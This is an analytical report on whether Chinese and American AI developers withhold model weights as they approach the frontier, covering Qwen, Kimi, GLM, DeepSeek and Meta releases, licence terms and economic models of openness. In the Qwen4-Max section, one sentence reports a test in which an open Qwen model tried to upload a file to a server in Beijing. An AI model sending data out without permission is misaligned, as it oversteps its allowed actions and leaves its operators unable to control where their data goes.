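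The claim that closed weights stay closed is false for Meta in general, but it has held so far for its current flagships. Version 1.2 was Meta's flagship for four weeks, and Meta released its weights six weeks after that period ended. This is a bigger concession than OpenAI made with gpt-oss, which was never a flagship. Muse Wonder will be a better test, because Meta could publish its weights once it has a stronger model to sell, which would be consistent with Wang's "generally".

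## Did Chinese developers close their models as they caught up?

Of the four Chinese developers that came close to the frontier in 2026, only Alibaba closed its flagship. It withheld that model's weights in the spring, published the next flagship's weights in August, and kept the one after that closed in November. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI kept publishing weights. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, and Moonshot published the model's weights less than two weeks later. But Moonshot started asking large hosting companies to negotiate with it before selling access to its models.

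### When did Alibaba start closing its best models?

Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing company, launched its Qwen series in 2023 and published most of the models under the Apache 2.0 license. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times, exceeding downloads of Meta's Llama. Developers had built about 113,000 variants of Qwen models.

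Alibaba's Max models were all closed until August 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published by DeepLearning.AI, dates the Max line to January 2025 and describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model that anyone could download. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, reported the same for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Two other press accounts are therefore not quite right about when Alibaba began to hold back its best work. Jordamøn dates the change to September 2025 and calls Qwen3-Max the first major Alibaba model to launch without open weights, but DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, published when Qwen3-Max came out, mentions that Alibaba's other Max models were closed too. The summary line of Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, implies that Alibaba's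 flagships were open until November 2026.

Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, but in 2025 this made little difference to people who relied on downloads. On Artificial Analysis's index, the trillion-parameter model scored just behind Alibaba's best open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was less than a quarter of its size.

The move to closed models became more serious around the beginning of April 2026, about a week before Meta released Muse Spark. Within three days, Alibaba launched an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and the coding model Qwen3.6-Plus, all through its API only. Qwen3.5-Omni is the clearest case of a product line going from open to closed, because Alibaba had published its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, under Apache 2.0. Alibaba had already stopped publishing its Wan video models. It published versions 2.1 and 2.2 but not 2.5 or later ones, although more than 100 developers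 backed a request for the weights.

Qwen3.7-Max, which followed, was also closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* calls it the smartest Chinese language model on Artificial Analysis's index, where it scored 56.6, less than a point behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It ranked fifth or seventh in the world, depending on how one counts models with several reasoning settings. The Qwen models that people could download then, such as Qwen3.6-27B, were much smaller and less capable. Alibaba had therefore adopted tiered release, as Google had with Gemini and Gemma, while it led China and was close to the best American models. Up to this point, Alibaba's record fits the claim that developers publish less as they catch up.

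### Why it closed them

Alibaba said little about why it closed its models. It said that it had not abandoned open source and would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". The press mostly inferred its motives from its finances. Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, cites analysts who linked the change to fierce competition in Chinese online shopping, which was hurting Alibaba's profits. Jordamøn points to the company's target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40 percent a year, and to the $53 billion it had pledged to spend on AI infrastructure. Alibaba also raised some cloud and storage prices by as much as 34 percent and began charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. DeepLearning.AI noted that the Qwen team's leadership had also changed.

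The price rises make revenue a plausible motive. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba can sell them, for their finished products. On that view, publishing weights brings in cloud customers. The spring closures suggest that Alibaba no longer thought this was enough reason to release its best models openly, or that it expected the smaller ones to attract customers just as well.

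### Why it published Qwen3.8-Max

On 3 August 2026, Chinese time, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the next week, which it did. Later that month it also published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, ranking fifth overall and second among open-weight models. A few months earlier, Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, though by rank that model was about as close to the frontier. Distance from the frontier therefore can't explain why Alibaba released only the newer model's weights.

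Competition from other Chinese developers explains it better. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns having the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days later. According to Lv, DeepSeek and others had shown that cheap open models win market share, and Alibaba wanted influence over the software people will build around AI agents more than profit from a closed API.

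Usage figures from that week support the same conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, reported that Chinese companies had made eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The article names seven of those companies, and Alibaba, its main subject, isn't among them.

Alibaba held back some of Qwen3.8-Max's abilities when it released the weights. The downloadable version handles only text and lacks the full million-token context of the hosted version, which also accepts pictures and video through the API. DeepLearning.AI found these limits disappointing. Alibaba's custom licence also requires a separate agreement for any company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, and takes in more than $50 million a year. Alibaba released the much smaller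 Qwen3.8-27B with all its abilities and under Apache 2.0.

The idea that Beijing ordered Alibaba to publish is speculation, though Beijing may have been pleased by the reopening. Neither Lv nor DeepLearning.AI reports an order, and both give commercial reasons. Zhang's article in the Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks open models embed Chinese technical standards in the work of developers around the world. That shows why the state might want companies to publish, but a state newspaper's approval of a decision doesn't show who made it, and the Global Times might not have reported an order even if there had been one. Better evidence is that Alibaba closed its flagship again three months later, which would be odd if it were under a standing instruction to publish.

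### Qwen4-Max is closed again

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 through its API and its own apps. The launch post doesn't mention publishing the weights and promises only smaller open models from the same series, according to the Korean summary *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, also reported that Alibaba had not made the model open-weight and that smaller versions would be available soon.

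Alibaba gave no reason for keeping the model closed. Safety is a possible reason, but the precautions Alibaba described to customers don't explain the decision, because they make a model safer to publish. The company said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and had added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan connects these precautions with an October report by the Canadian company Cohere that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

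Alibaba might also have wanted to protect its design. Qwen3.8-Max enlarged an architecture that Alibaba had used since Qwen3.5, whereas Qwen4-Max has new parts. But the smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba has promised to publish will presumably reveal at least some of that design. Commercial motives seem more likely, but nobody outside the company knows what changed between August and November.

Qwen4-Max doesn't seem to have put Alibaba at the frontier either. By the company's own figures, it came first on four of 16 tests, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 ahead on the others. It beat Opus 5.5 on one coding test, DeepSWE, by 75.7 to 74.2, but scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. So Alibaba closed a model that was weaker in several respects than Kimi K3.1, whose weights Moonshot had just released.

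### DeepSeek

Of the four developers, DeepSeek has given up the most control over its models. It published the weights of its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on the day it launched the preview version. On 10 September 2026 it released V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, and again published the weights and a technical report the same day (DeepSeek, 2026). It used the MIT licence, which lets companies of any size use the model commercially and sell access to it (Franzen, 2026).

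DeepSeek was also probably the furthest from the frontier for much of the year. DeepLearning.AI named Moonshot and Z.ai, but not DeepSeek, among the Chinese developers that had traded the lead in open models. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash beat some flagship models, including its V4 Pro, but Franzen found that early independent results showed good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

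DeepSeek has several reasons to publish its model weights, and one is a shortage of chips. A developer that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses little when other companies serve the rest. DeepSeek charges half price outside peak hours to spread demand. In early August the programming service OpenCode warned its users about errors with V4 Flash because of "unprecedented traffic volume". In the V4.1 Flash announcement, DeepSeek said it would try various ways to get the model deployed more widely, and it invited companies with about 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster to get in touch.

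The chip shortage explains why DeepSeek loses little by publishing its models, but not what it gains. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closing a model gives only a brief advantage because others catch up, and that a company's lasting value is its team. He thought engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness earns a company respect and makes people want to join it. Sutskever had made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2016, but Liang presented openness as a lasting policy.

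### Z.ai

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In July it was nine points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August and did much better, scoring 60, level with Kimi K3 and two points above Qwen3.8-Max.

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to its subscribers first and later published the weights, despite the model's ability to find security flaws. According to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), the company reported that the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in 40-year-old code. It beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws in code, but did worse on other cybersecurity tests.

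Publishing also hasn't stopped Z.ai from earning money on GLM-5.3. Amazon's cloud service sells access to the model and pays Z.ai a share based on use. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 5 percent on the news in October, according to a headline listed in 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Such a deal appeals to a Chinese developer because a big cloud platform saves it from building its own sales network abroad, according to the same headline. Z.ai had planned an open-source licence for GLM-5.3. If it kept to that plan, Amazon had no legal need to pay and was presumably paying for technical support or a good relationship.

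Z.ai has since become more careful about timing. It launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November without weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes its promise to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening", but Z.ai gave no date. It also held back the general API until it had finished a safety assessment. Because Z.ai delayed a product it charges for, its safety explanation is more believable than if it had delayed only the weights. Z.ai also helped write the risk guidelines that Tse and colleagues published, which cover this kind of release.

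### Moonshot AI

Moonshot, founded in 2023, became more open as it improved. Its first Kimi model was closed and, according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, attracted so little interest that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later ones. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 and gained users in the United States, where hardly anyone had heard of the company. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to build its own agent, and the food delivery company DoorDash uses it for simpler tasks.

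Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight language model yet. Moonshot said it was competitive with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, and better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model that good until early 2027, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. In independent tests the following month, K3 was the best open-weight model and trailed only a few closed ones.

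Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, and Moonshot again sold hosted access first. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. No open-weight model had ranked so high before. By 5 November people could download the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In between, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 59, so if Artificial Analysis had not revised the index, K3.1 Pro was four points behind the frontier when its weights came out.

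K3.1 Pro did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out. After more than 17,500 sessions, it was first among open-weight models but only 13th overall. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports this alongside Moonshot's own table, in which K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot lists Opus 5.5 at 66.4 on that test, while Alibaba's chart lists it at 59.6. A difference of nearly seven points for the same model is a good reason not to rely on companies' own comparisons.

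According to Interconnected, Moonshot has three commercial reasons for staying open. Publishing weights made it famous, and K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. It doesn't have enough chips and had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3. And some customers, especially outside China, won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company, so they can use Kimi only if they or someone they trust can run it. Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, has no comparable capacity problem because it runs China's largest cloud computing business. That helps explain why Alibaba is more tempted to sell exclusive access, although it had the same cloud business when it published Qwen3.8-Max in August.

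Moonshot says that, to limit misuse, it removed data on hacking from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, though a determined attacker could still fine-tune the model on such data.

| Model | First hosted access in 2026 | Weights | Standing at release |
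|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | Best open-weight model |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2–3 August | About a week later, text only | Fifth overall, second among open models |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Later | Level with Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | Same day | Good value, no clear lead |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November | Second overall |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | None promised | First on 4 of 16 tests, by Alibaba's count |
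| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised, without a date | No independent score at launch |

### Kimi K3's licence, clause by clause

Kimi K2's licence was the MIT licence plus a requirement that any product built on the model display the name "Kimi K2" if it had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares this with the K3 licence, which is more restrictive. K3's licence grants everyone a free right to use, change, share and sell the model, subject to five conditions, which Moonshot AI published with the weights.

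Under the first clause, people who pass on copies of the model must include the licence, and everyone who uses the model must obey the law.

The second clause covers companies that sell access to AI models, which Moonshot calls "Model as a Service". This business consists of letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with real control over its inputs, for example through an API. It doesn't include building a model into particular features of a finished product, or only relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The threshold counts the group's revenue from all sources, not just Kimi. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

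Under this clause, a company above the threshold needs the agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, not just before selling access to it. A large cloud company that hosts only other developers' models would therefore still have to negotiate before putting K3 in its email program.

The third clause keeps K2's rule about displaying the name, with the same thresholds. The $20 million figure in the second clause refers to a whole group's revenue in a year, while the one in the third refers to a single product's revenue in a month.

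The fourth clause exempts internal use from the agreement and name requirements, as long as no outsider gets the model, its outputs or its abilities. It also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a hosting company that Moonshot has certified. The fifth clause is the usual disclaimer of warranties and liability.

| User | Separate agreement? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
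| A bank whose staff use K3 on its own servers | No | No |
| A start-up with a small app built on K3 | No | No |
| A retailer whose K3 shopping assistant has 150 million monthly users | No | Yes |
| A hosting company with $10 million in yearly revenue | No | Only above the clause 3 thresholds |
| A cloud company with $1 billion in yearly revenue that sells access to K3 | Yes | Depends on its deal with Moonshot |

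Moonshot's licence requires an agreement only from hosting companies above a revenue threshold. Mistral's licence for Large 4 has no revenue threshold, and Meta's for Muse Spark Open doesn't limit the requirement to hosting companies. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold than Moonshot's but also covers coding assistants. DeepSeek requires no such agreement.

### Is this a milder form of closing?

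The licence terms change little for most businesses, which can download K3, adapt it and build products on it. The terms change nothing for researchers. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source", although the press release that Gordon quotes used "open-source".

Most people can't run K3, though, because the download is 1.56 terabytes, far more than any home computer can hold in memory. Nearly everyone will therefore use it through a hosting company. By controlling who may host the model, Moonshot controls a good deal of the access to it, much as a company does with closed weights. On the day Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter listed seven companies offering K3, and most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts that don't have to pay the developer usually compete by charging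 less. Matching prices on the first day are what one would expect if hosts have to share their revenue with Moonshot, but they are weak evidence of that, because the model is expensive for anyone to run.

A hosting company can also add restrictions that aren't in a model's licence. The American data company Databricks describes the Kimi models it sells as "proprietary" and forbids customers from using them, or their outputs, to build competing AI systems. K3's own licence contains no such ban, so someone who can afford the hardware to run it has more freedom than someone who rents a Kimi model from Databricks.

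Moonshot still gives up much more control than a company with closed weights. The licence is best understood as a charge on resellers, introduced when Moonshot had a model that large cloud companies wanted to sell. K2 had reached far fewer American customers than K3, and its licence required only that its name appear on the screen. Moonshot tightened its terms in that limited sense as it caught up, but it also became more open about weights than it had been at the start.

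The gap between hosted access and published weights has a similar effect. K3 was available only from Moonshot for 11 days, and K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks. Moonshot earns some money from the most eager customers in that time. But it set a deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights and roughly met it, and a delay that short doesn't leave the public with an outdated model, as Meta's nine-week delay with Muse Spark Open did.

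### Late flagships

At the end of November 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai were both late with their largest upcoming models. DeepSeek has said that V4.1 Pro will replace V4 Pro but hasn't given a date, and since September it has sent requests for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it may not appear until early 2027 or later, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4, a stopgap, it said that a much larger model would arrive soon, which is hard to reconcile with a long delay.

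The News International blames American developers' improved ability to block distillation and a US rule that took effect on 19 November, which requires licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced chips in other countries. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation altogether.

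These delays are not closures, because neither company has released its model in any form. They could still make Chinese developers more or less open later. With fewer chips, developers would depend more on foreign hosting companies to serve their users, which is a reason to publish weights. But a 3-trillion-parameter model that took an extra half-year to train would also be more expensive to give away. Z.ai has not said whether it will publish GLM-5.5.

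## What commercial reasons does a developer near the lead have to close?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Those companies compete largely on price, which pushes it towards the cost of running the model, and the developer can't charge much more than they do. The better the model, the more the developer loses, because customers would have paid a premium for the best model but not much for a mediocre one.

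### A laggard, a leader and a company with other income

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. If it keeps the weights closed, it sells N units of access at a price p, and each unit costs r to run. If it publishes the weights, competition removes nearly all of that profit, but the developer gets other benefits, such as fame, job applicants and customers for its other services. Call the value of these benefits B. Publishing is the more profitable choice if

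B > (p − r) × N

In the invented examples below, running the model costs $1 per million tokens, the model sells for one year, and publishing is worth $60 million to each developer.

| Developer | Price per million tokens if closed | Tokens sold if closed | Profit given up by publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | $2 | 10 trillion | $10 million | Publish |
| Leader | $10 | 50 trillion | $450 million | Close |
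| Company with an equally good model but other income | $10 | 5 trillion | $45 million | Publish |

The laggard can charge only $2 because its customers could download a model that is nearly as good. The third company uses its model mainly in its own ad-funded apps and sells little access to outsiders. If it later built an API business as big as the leader's, it would also give up $450 million by publishing, so it should close. Meta roughly followed this path. It gave Llama away while it earned its money from advertising, and it closed Muse Spark as it prepared to sell access to businesses.

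Other income can also raise the benefit of publishing. A cloud company rents out the computers on which other people run open-weight models. If publishing a leading model brought in an extra $500 million of profit from rentals, the company should publish it even if it could have sold as much access as the leader. Eddie Wu made a similar argument for Alibaba's Qwen models, though Alibaba has since closed Qwen4-Max.

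The licence also affects how much a developer loses by publishing. If the leader could keep $400 million of its $450 million by charging hosting companies a fee, publishing would cost it only $50 million and would be worth doing. The terms that Mistral and Moonshot set for hosting companies make most sense as an attempt to collect part of the premium without closing the weights, which works only if the hosting companies pay.

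### What customers pay for closed models

Market data fit this account fairly well. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies prices and usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. During 2025, the number of companies that run models for paying customers grew from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers served open-weight models, and some models had more than 20 sellers. At the same benchmark score, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. Demirer and colleagues explain that companies hosting the same open model undercut each other, while the developer of a closed model controls who may sell it and can keep the price up.

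Most customers pay the higher price anyway. Open-weight models never made up more than 30 percent of the tokens in this data. Nagle and Yue (2025), who also used OpenRouter, found that closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Those averages imply that closed models collected about 96 percent of the money (0.8 × 6 = 4.8, against 0.2 × 1 = 0.2). The figure is rough and comes from a service that handles just under 1 percent of the market, but it suggests how much revenue a successful closed developer would put at risk by releasing its weights.

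A developer that published its weights would not necessarily see its price fall by 90 percent. Benchmarks tend to overstate the quality of open-weight models, so part of the price gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Demirer and colleagues also think that open and closed models differ in ways that benchmark scores don't capture. The effect of publishing on price would be clearer from a model sold first as closed and then as open. Kimi K3 comes close, and on the day Moonshot published its weights, most hosts charged the same as Moonshot, perhaps because of the licence.

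A developer probably could not make up for a lower price by selling more. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a hosting company cuts the price of a model by 10 percent, it sells slightly more than 10 percent more tokens in the short run. Its revenue hardly changes, and it has to pay for running the extra tokens. Some of the new customers presumably come from other companies that host the same model, so sales would rise even less if every company cut its price.

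Only some customers pay a premium for the leading model. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, but people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones and have little reason to pay for the best. A developer slightly behind the leader can therefore still profit from a closed model that is good at something customers value. Being near the frontier helps, but the commercial case for closing depends on sales, which a high score on a general index doesn't guarantee.

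Publishing also affects competitors' prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that each major open-weight release led to measurable price cuts by closed-model developers. A trailing developer that publishes can therefore reduce the leader's income as well as gain users. Altman had a similar aim in 2022, although OpenAI was then well ahead and wanted to weaken newcomers. The leader has no such reason to publish its best model, because doing so would mostly destroy its own price premium.

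### A game with two periods

The inequality treats publishing as a single decision with no effect on later competition. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a mathematical game in which a developer's openness today affects whether it keeps its customer tomorrow. The game has four participants:

- the incumbent, a developer with the only AI model on the market in the first period
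- the deployer, a company that fine-tunes an AI model and builds an app on it
- the entrant, a second developer, which arrives in the second period
- the users, who use the app more if it is better.

In the first period, the incumbent sets either a high or a low fee per unit of use and chooses a level of openness, η₁, between zero and some maximum. Openness here covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into fine-tuning. For simplicity, Xu and colleagues set the app's quality equal to this effort and the amount of use equal to the quality, so Q₁ stands for all three.

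In the second period, the entrant offers its own AI model at the low fee. The incumbent sets its fee and openness again, and the deployer picks one of the two models and fine-tunes it. The deployer's choice depends on these costs, where c is a constant and η₂ and ηₑ are the second-period openness of the incumbent and the entrant.

| Which AI model the deployer adapts | Cost of reaching quality Q |
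|---|---|
| The incumbent's, first period | cQ² / (1 + η₁) |
| The incumbent's, second period | cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] |
| The entrant's, second period | cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + ηₑ)] |

The incumbent's early openness, η₁, lowers two of these costs. It makes the incumbent's AI model cheaper to adapt in the first period, so the deployer builds a better app, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more fees. But it also makes the entrant's AI model cheaper to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse public tools and technical information when it switches.

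The term kQ₁ is the feedback from use to quality, which Xu and colleagues call the data flywheel, and k measures its strength. A deployer that has worked with an AI model for a while knows the model's weaknesses and has built its testing around that model, so further improvements to its app cost less as long as it doesn't switch. The feedback improves the app but doesn't make the underlying AI model more capable.

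The second period is the last, so neither developer has future business to protect in it. Both open fully, and the incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee. The deployer stays with the incumbent if and only if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, meaning that what it has learned by using the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the help the incumbent's openness has given the entrant.

The incumbent knows this in advance, which leaves it with three strategies worth considering:

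- Harvest: open fully, charge the high fee, and accept that the deployer will leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee, but open only as far as is possible without losing the deployer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the AI model more and learns more. The incumbent can then open further than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the game with an app that earns 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, c equal to 1, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give the incumbent the following total profits over the two periods.

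| Strength of feedback (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (full) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When the feedback is weak, the incumbent would have to give up too much income now to keep the deployer, so it opens fully and takes the income available. At a feedback strength of 0.20, trying to keep the deployer becomes worthwhile, and the incumbent cuts openness by more than three quarters. At 0.25, it is confident of keeping the deployer and opens most of the way again, at the low fee.

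A developer that is sure to lose its customer is therefore fully open, like the laggard in the simple example. A developer that is sure to win fits that example less easily. It is much more open than one whose position is in doubt, because wider use ties the customer to it more firmly. If real companies behaved like this, openness would fall and then rise as a developer's position improved.

### Does a sure winner really open up?

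The result about winners doesn't carry over well to a developer at the frontier. In the game, a developer is in a strong position when its customers find it expensive to switch, and Xu and colleagues assume that the two developers' models are about equally capable. A developer whose model is better than everyone else's can keep its customers without giving them more access.

The assumption about fees is an even bigger problem. In the game, the incumbent can charge the high fee while fully open because no other company sells access to its AI model. Xu and colleagues give Alibaba as an example of a company that releases adaptable models and also sells a hosted service for them. But with a permissive licence, Alibaba's competitors can sell the same models, and 20 of them would soon compete the fee away. The profits from Harvest and Dominate would shrink, and staying closed would look better.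 Licences that make hosting companies pay, like the one for Mistral Large 4, bring the real market closer to the game.

The strength of the feedback in practice is also unclear. In a given month, more than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model, and most of those using several gave more than 90 percent of their business to one. New Sonnet models from Anthropic took customers mainly from older Sonnet models. Both findings suggest that customers don't like to switch. However, the most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept first place for only a few months. Xu and colleagues warn that usage figures can't measure k, because customers may also stay with a developer for its better models or good marketing.

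In a variation of the game that is more useful for understanding Meta, the incumbent and the deployer merge, and the app has to use the incumbent's AI model. The merged company opens its model fully in both periods, because it has no customer to lose to the entrant and openness makes its own app cheaper to improve. Meta was in much the same position in the Llama years, as it used its models in its own apps and had no large API business to protect.

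Xu and colleagues also consider a rule that forces the incumbent to open fully. A company following Dominate would then lose its customer whatever it did, so it would switch to the high fee and earn what it could in the first period. If the feedback is strong enough, the deployer then does so much less fine-tuning that society ends up worse off. With the numbers above, forced opening would still do more good than harm at a feedback strength of 0.25, so it would do net harm only if the feedback were stronger than that.

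### A model in which opening costs revenue

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, assume directly that a developer loses revenue by opening. In their game, a developer of a general-purpose AI model bargains with a specialist company over how to divide the revenue from an improved version. The developer then chooses an openness level, ω, between 0 and 1. Its income, before costs, is

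[εω + δ(1 − ω)] × revenue

Here δ is the developer's negotiated share of revenue, and ε is the value of the reputation it gains from being open, as a share of revenue. Suppose revenue is $100 million, δ is 50 percent and ε is 10 percent. An almost completely closed developer gets nearly $50 million, a half-open one gets $30 million, and a fully open one gets only reputation, worth $10 million. Openness therefore replaces sales income with reputation at a fixed rate. Qiu and colleagues justify this by saying that the developer of an open model can no longer charge directly for its use.

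Opening has an advantage in this game too, because the specialist can then improve the model more cheaply, which raises total revenue. But starting with a better model doesn't make that improvement any larger, while it does increase both the revenue the developer gives up and the cost of release, which includes documentation and managing safety risks. The improvement can outweigh these losses when the model is weak, but the developer of a strong model generally prefers to close, even when openness would do a lot for its reputation.

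This result is close to the trend version of the claim, in which developers publish less as they catch up, but it follows largely from the assumptions. The game has only one developer, so the strength of that developer's model is absolute, not relative to a frontier. A 2023 flagship would still count as strong today, even though nobody would pay much for it. Qiu and colleagues point out that real closed models have outperformed open ones in each generation, which agrees with their result. But the same pattern could appear if the richest companies preferred to keep their models closed from the beginning.

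The model is more useful for working out when a leader would publish its weights. Either ε has to be large, or the developer has to find a way to charge for an open model. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng seems to believe ε is large, since he thinks openness helps a lot with recruitment and respect. Moonshot is trying to charge for an open model through its licence.

### What bond and share prices can tell

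If publishing weights costs developers money, investors might be expected to notice. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared how financial markets moved around 23 open-weight and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

The main measure was the yield on American government bonds, the yearly return investors get for holding them. Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, using a statistical method that allows for overlapping releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Corporate bond yields moved similarly. The difference between open and closed releases is statistically fairly solid, but the rise around open releases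 is less certain and, in some checks, hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Open-weight models also tend to be further behind the frontier, and many are Chinese, so these factors, rather than openness, might explain the difference. Björkegren tested for this and found that neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier explained it. Among open releases, there was no clear difference between Chinese and other developers. Still, 47 releases is a small sample, and companies don't choose their release dates at random.

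We can learn very little from the bond results about why developers close their models, because long-term yields reflect what investors expect for economy-wide growth, inflation and demand for loans. Björkegren suggests, for example, that open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest in AI of their own, which could happen whether publishing made or lost the developer money.

Share prices would be better evidence, but the results are too noisy. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates were not statistically significant. The estimates also average over all developers' releases, so they don't show how Meta's shares reacted when Meta itself published a model. OpenAI,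 Anthropic and Mistral had no publicly traded shares during this period.

An open release can hurt other companies. Björkegren mentions the sell-off in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025, which commentators attributed to DeepSeek's release of its R1 reasoning model a week earlier. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value that day. Investors evidently feared that a cheap open model would reduce spending on chips, but their reaction does not show whether DeepSeek gained or lost by publishing the model.

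### Database companies and the cloud

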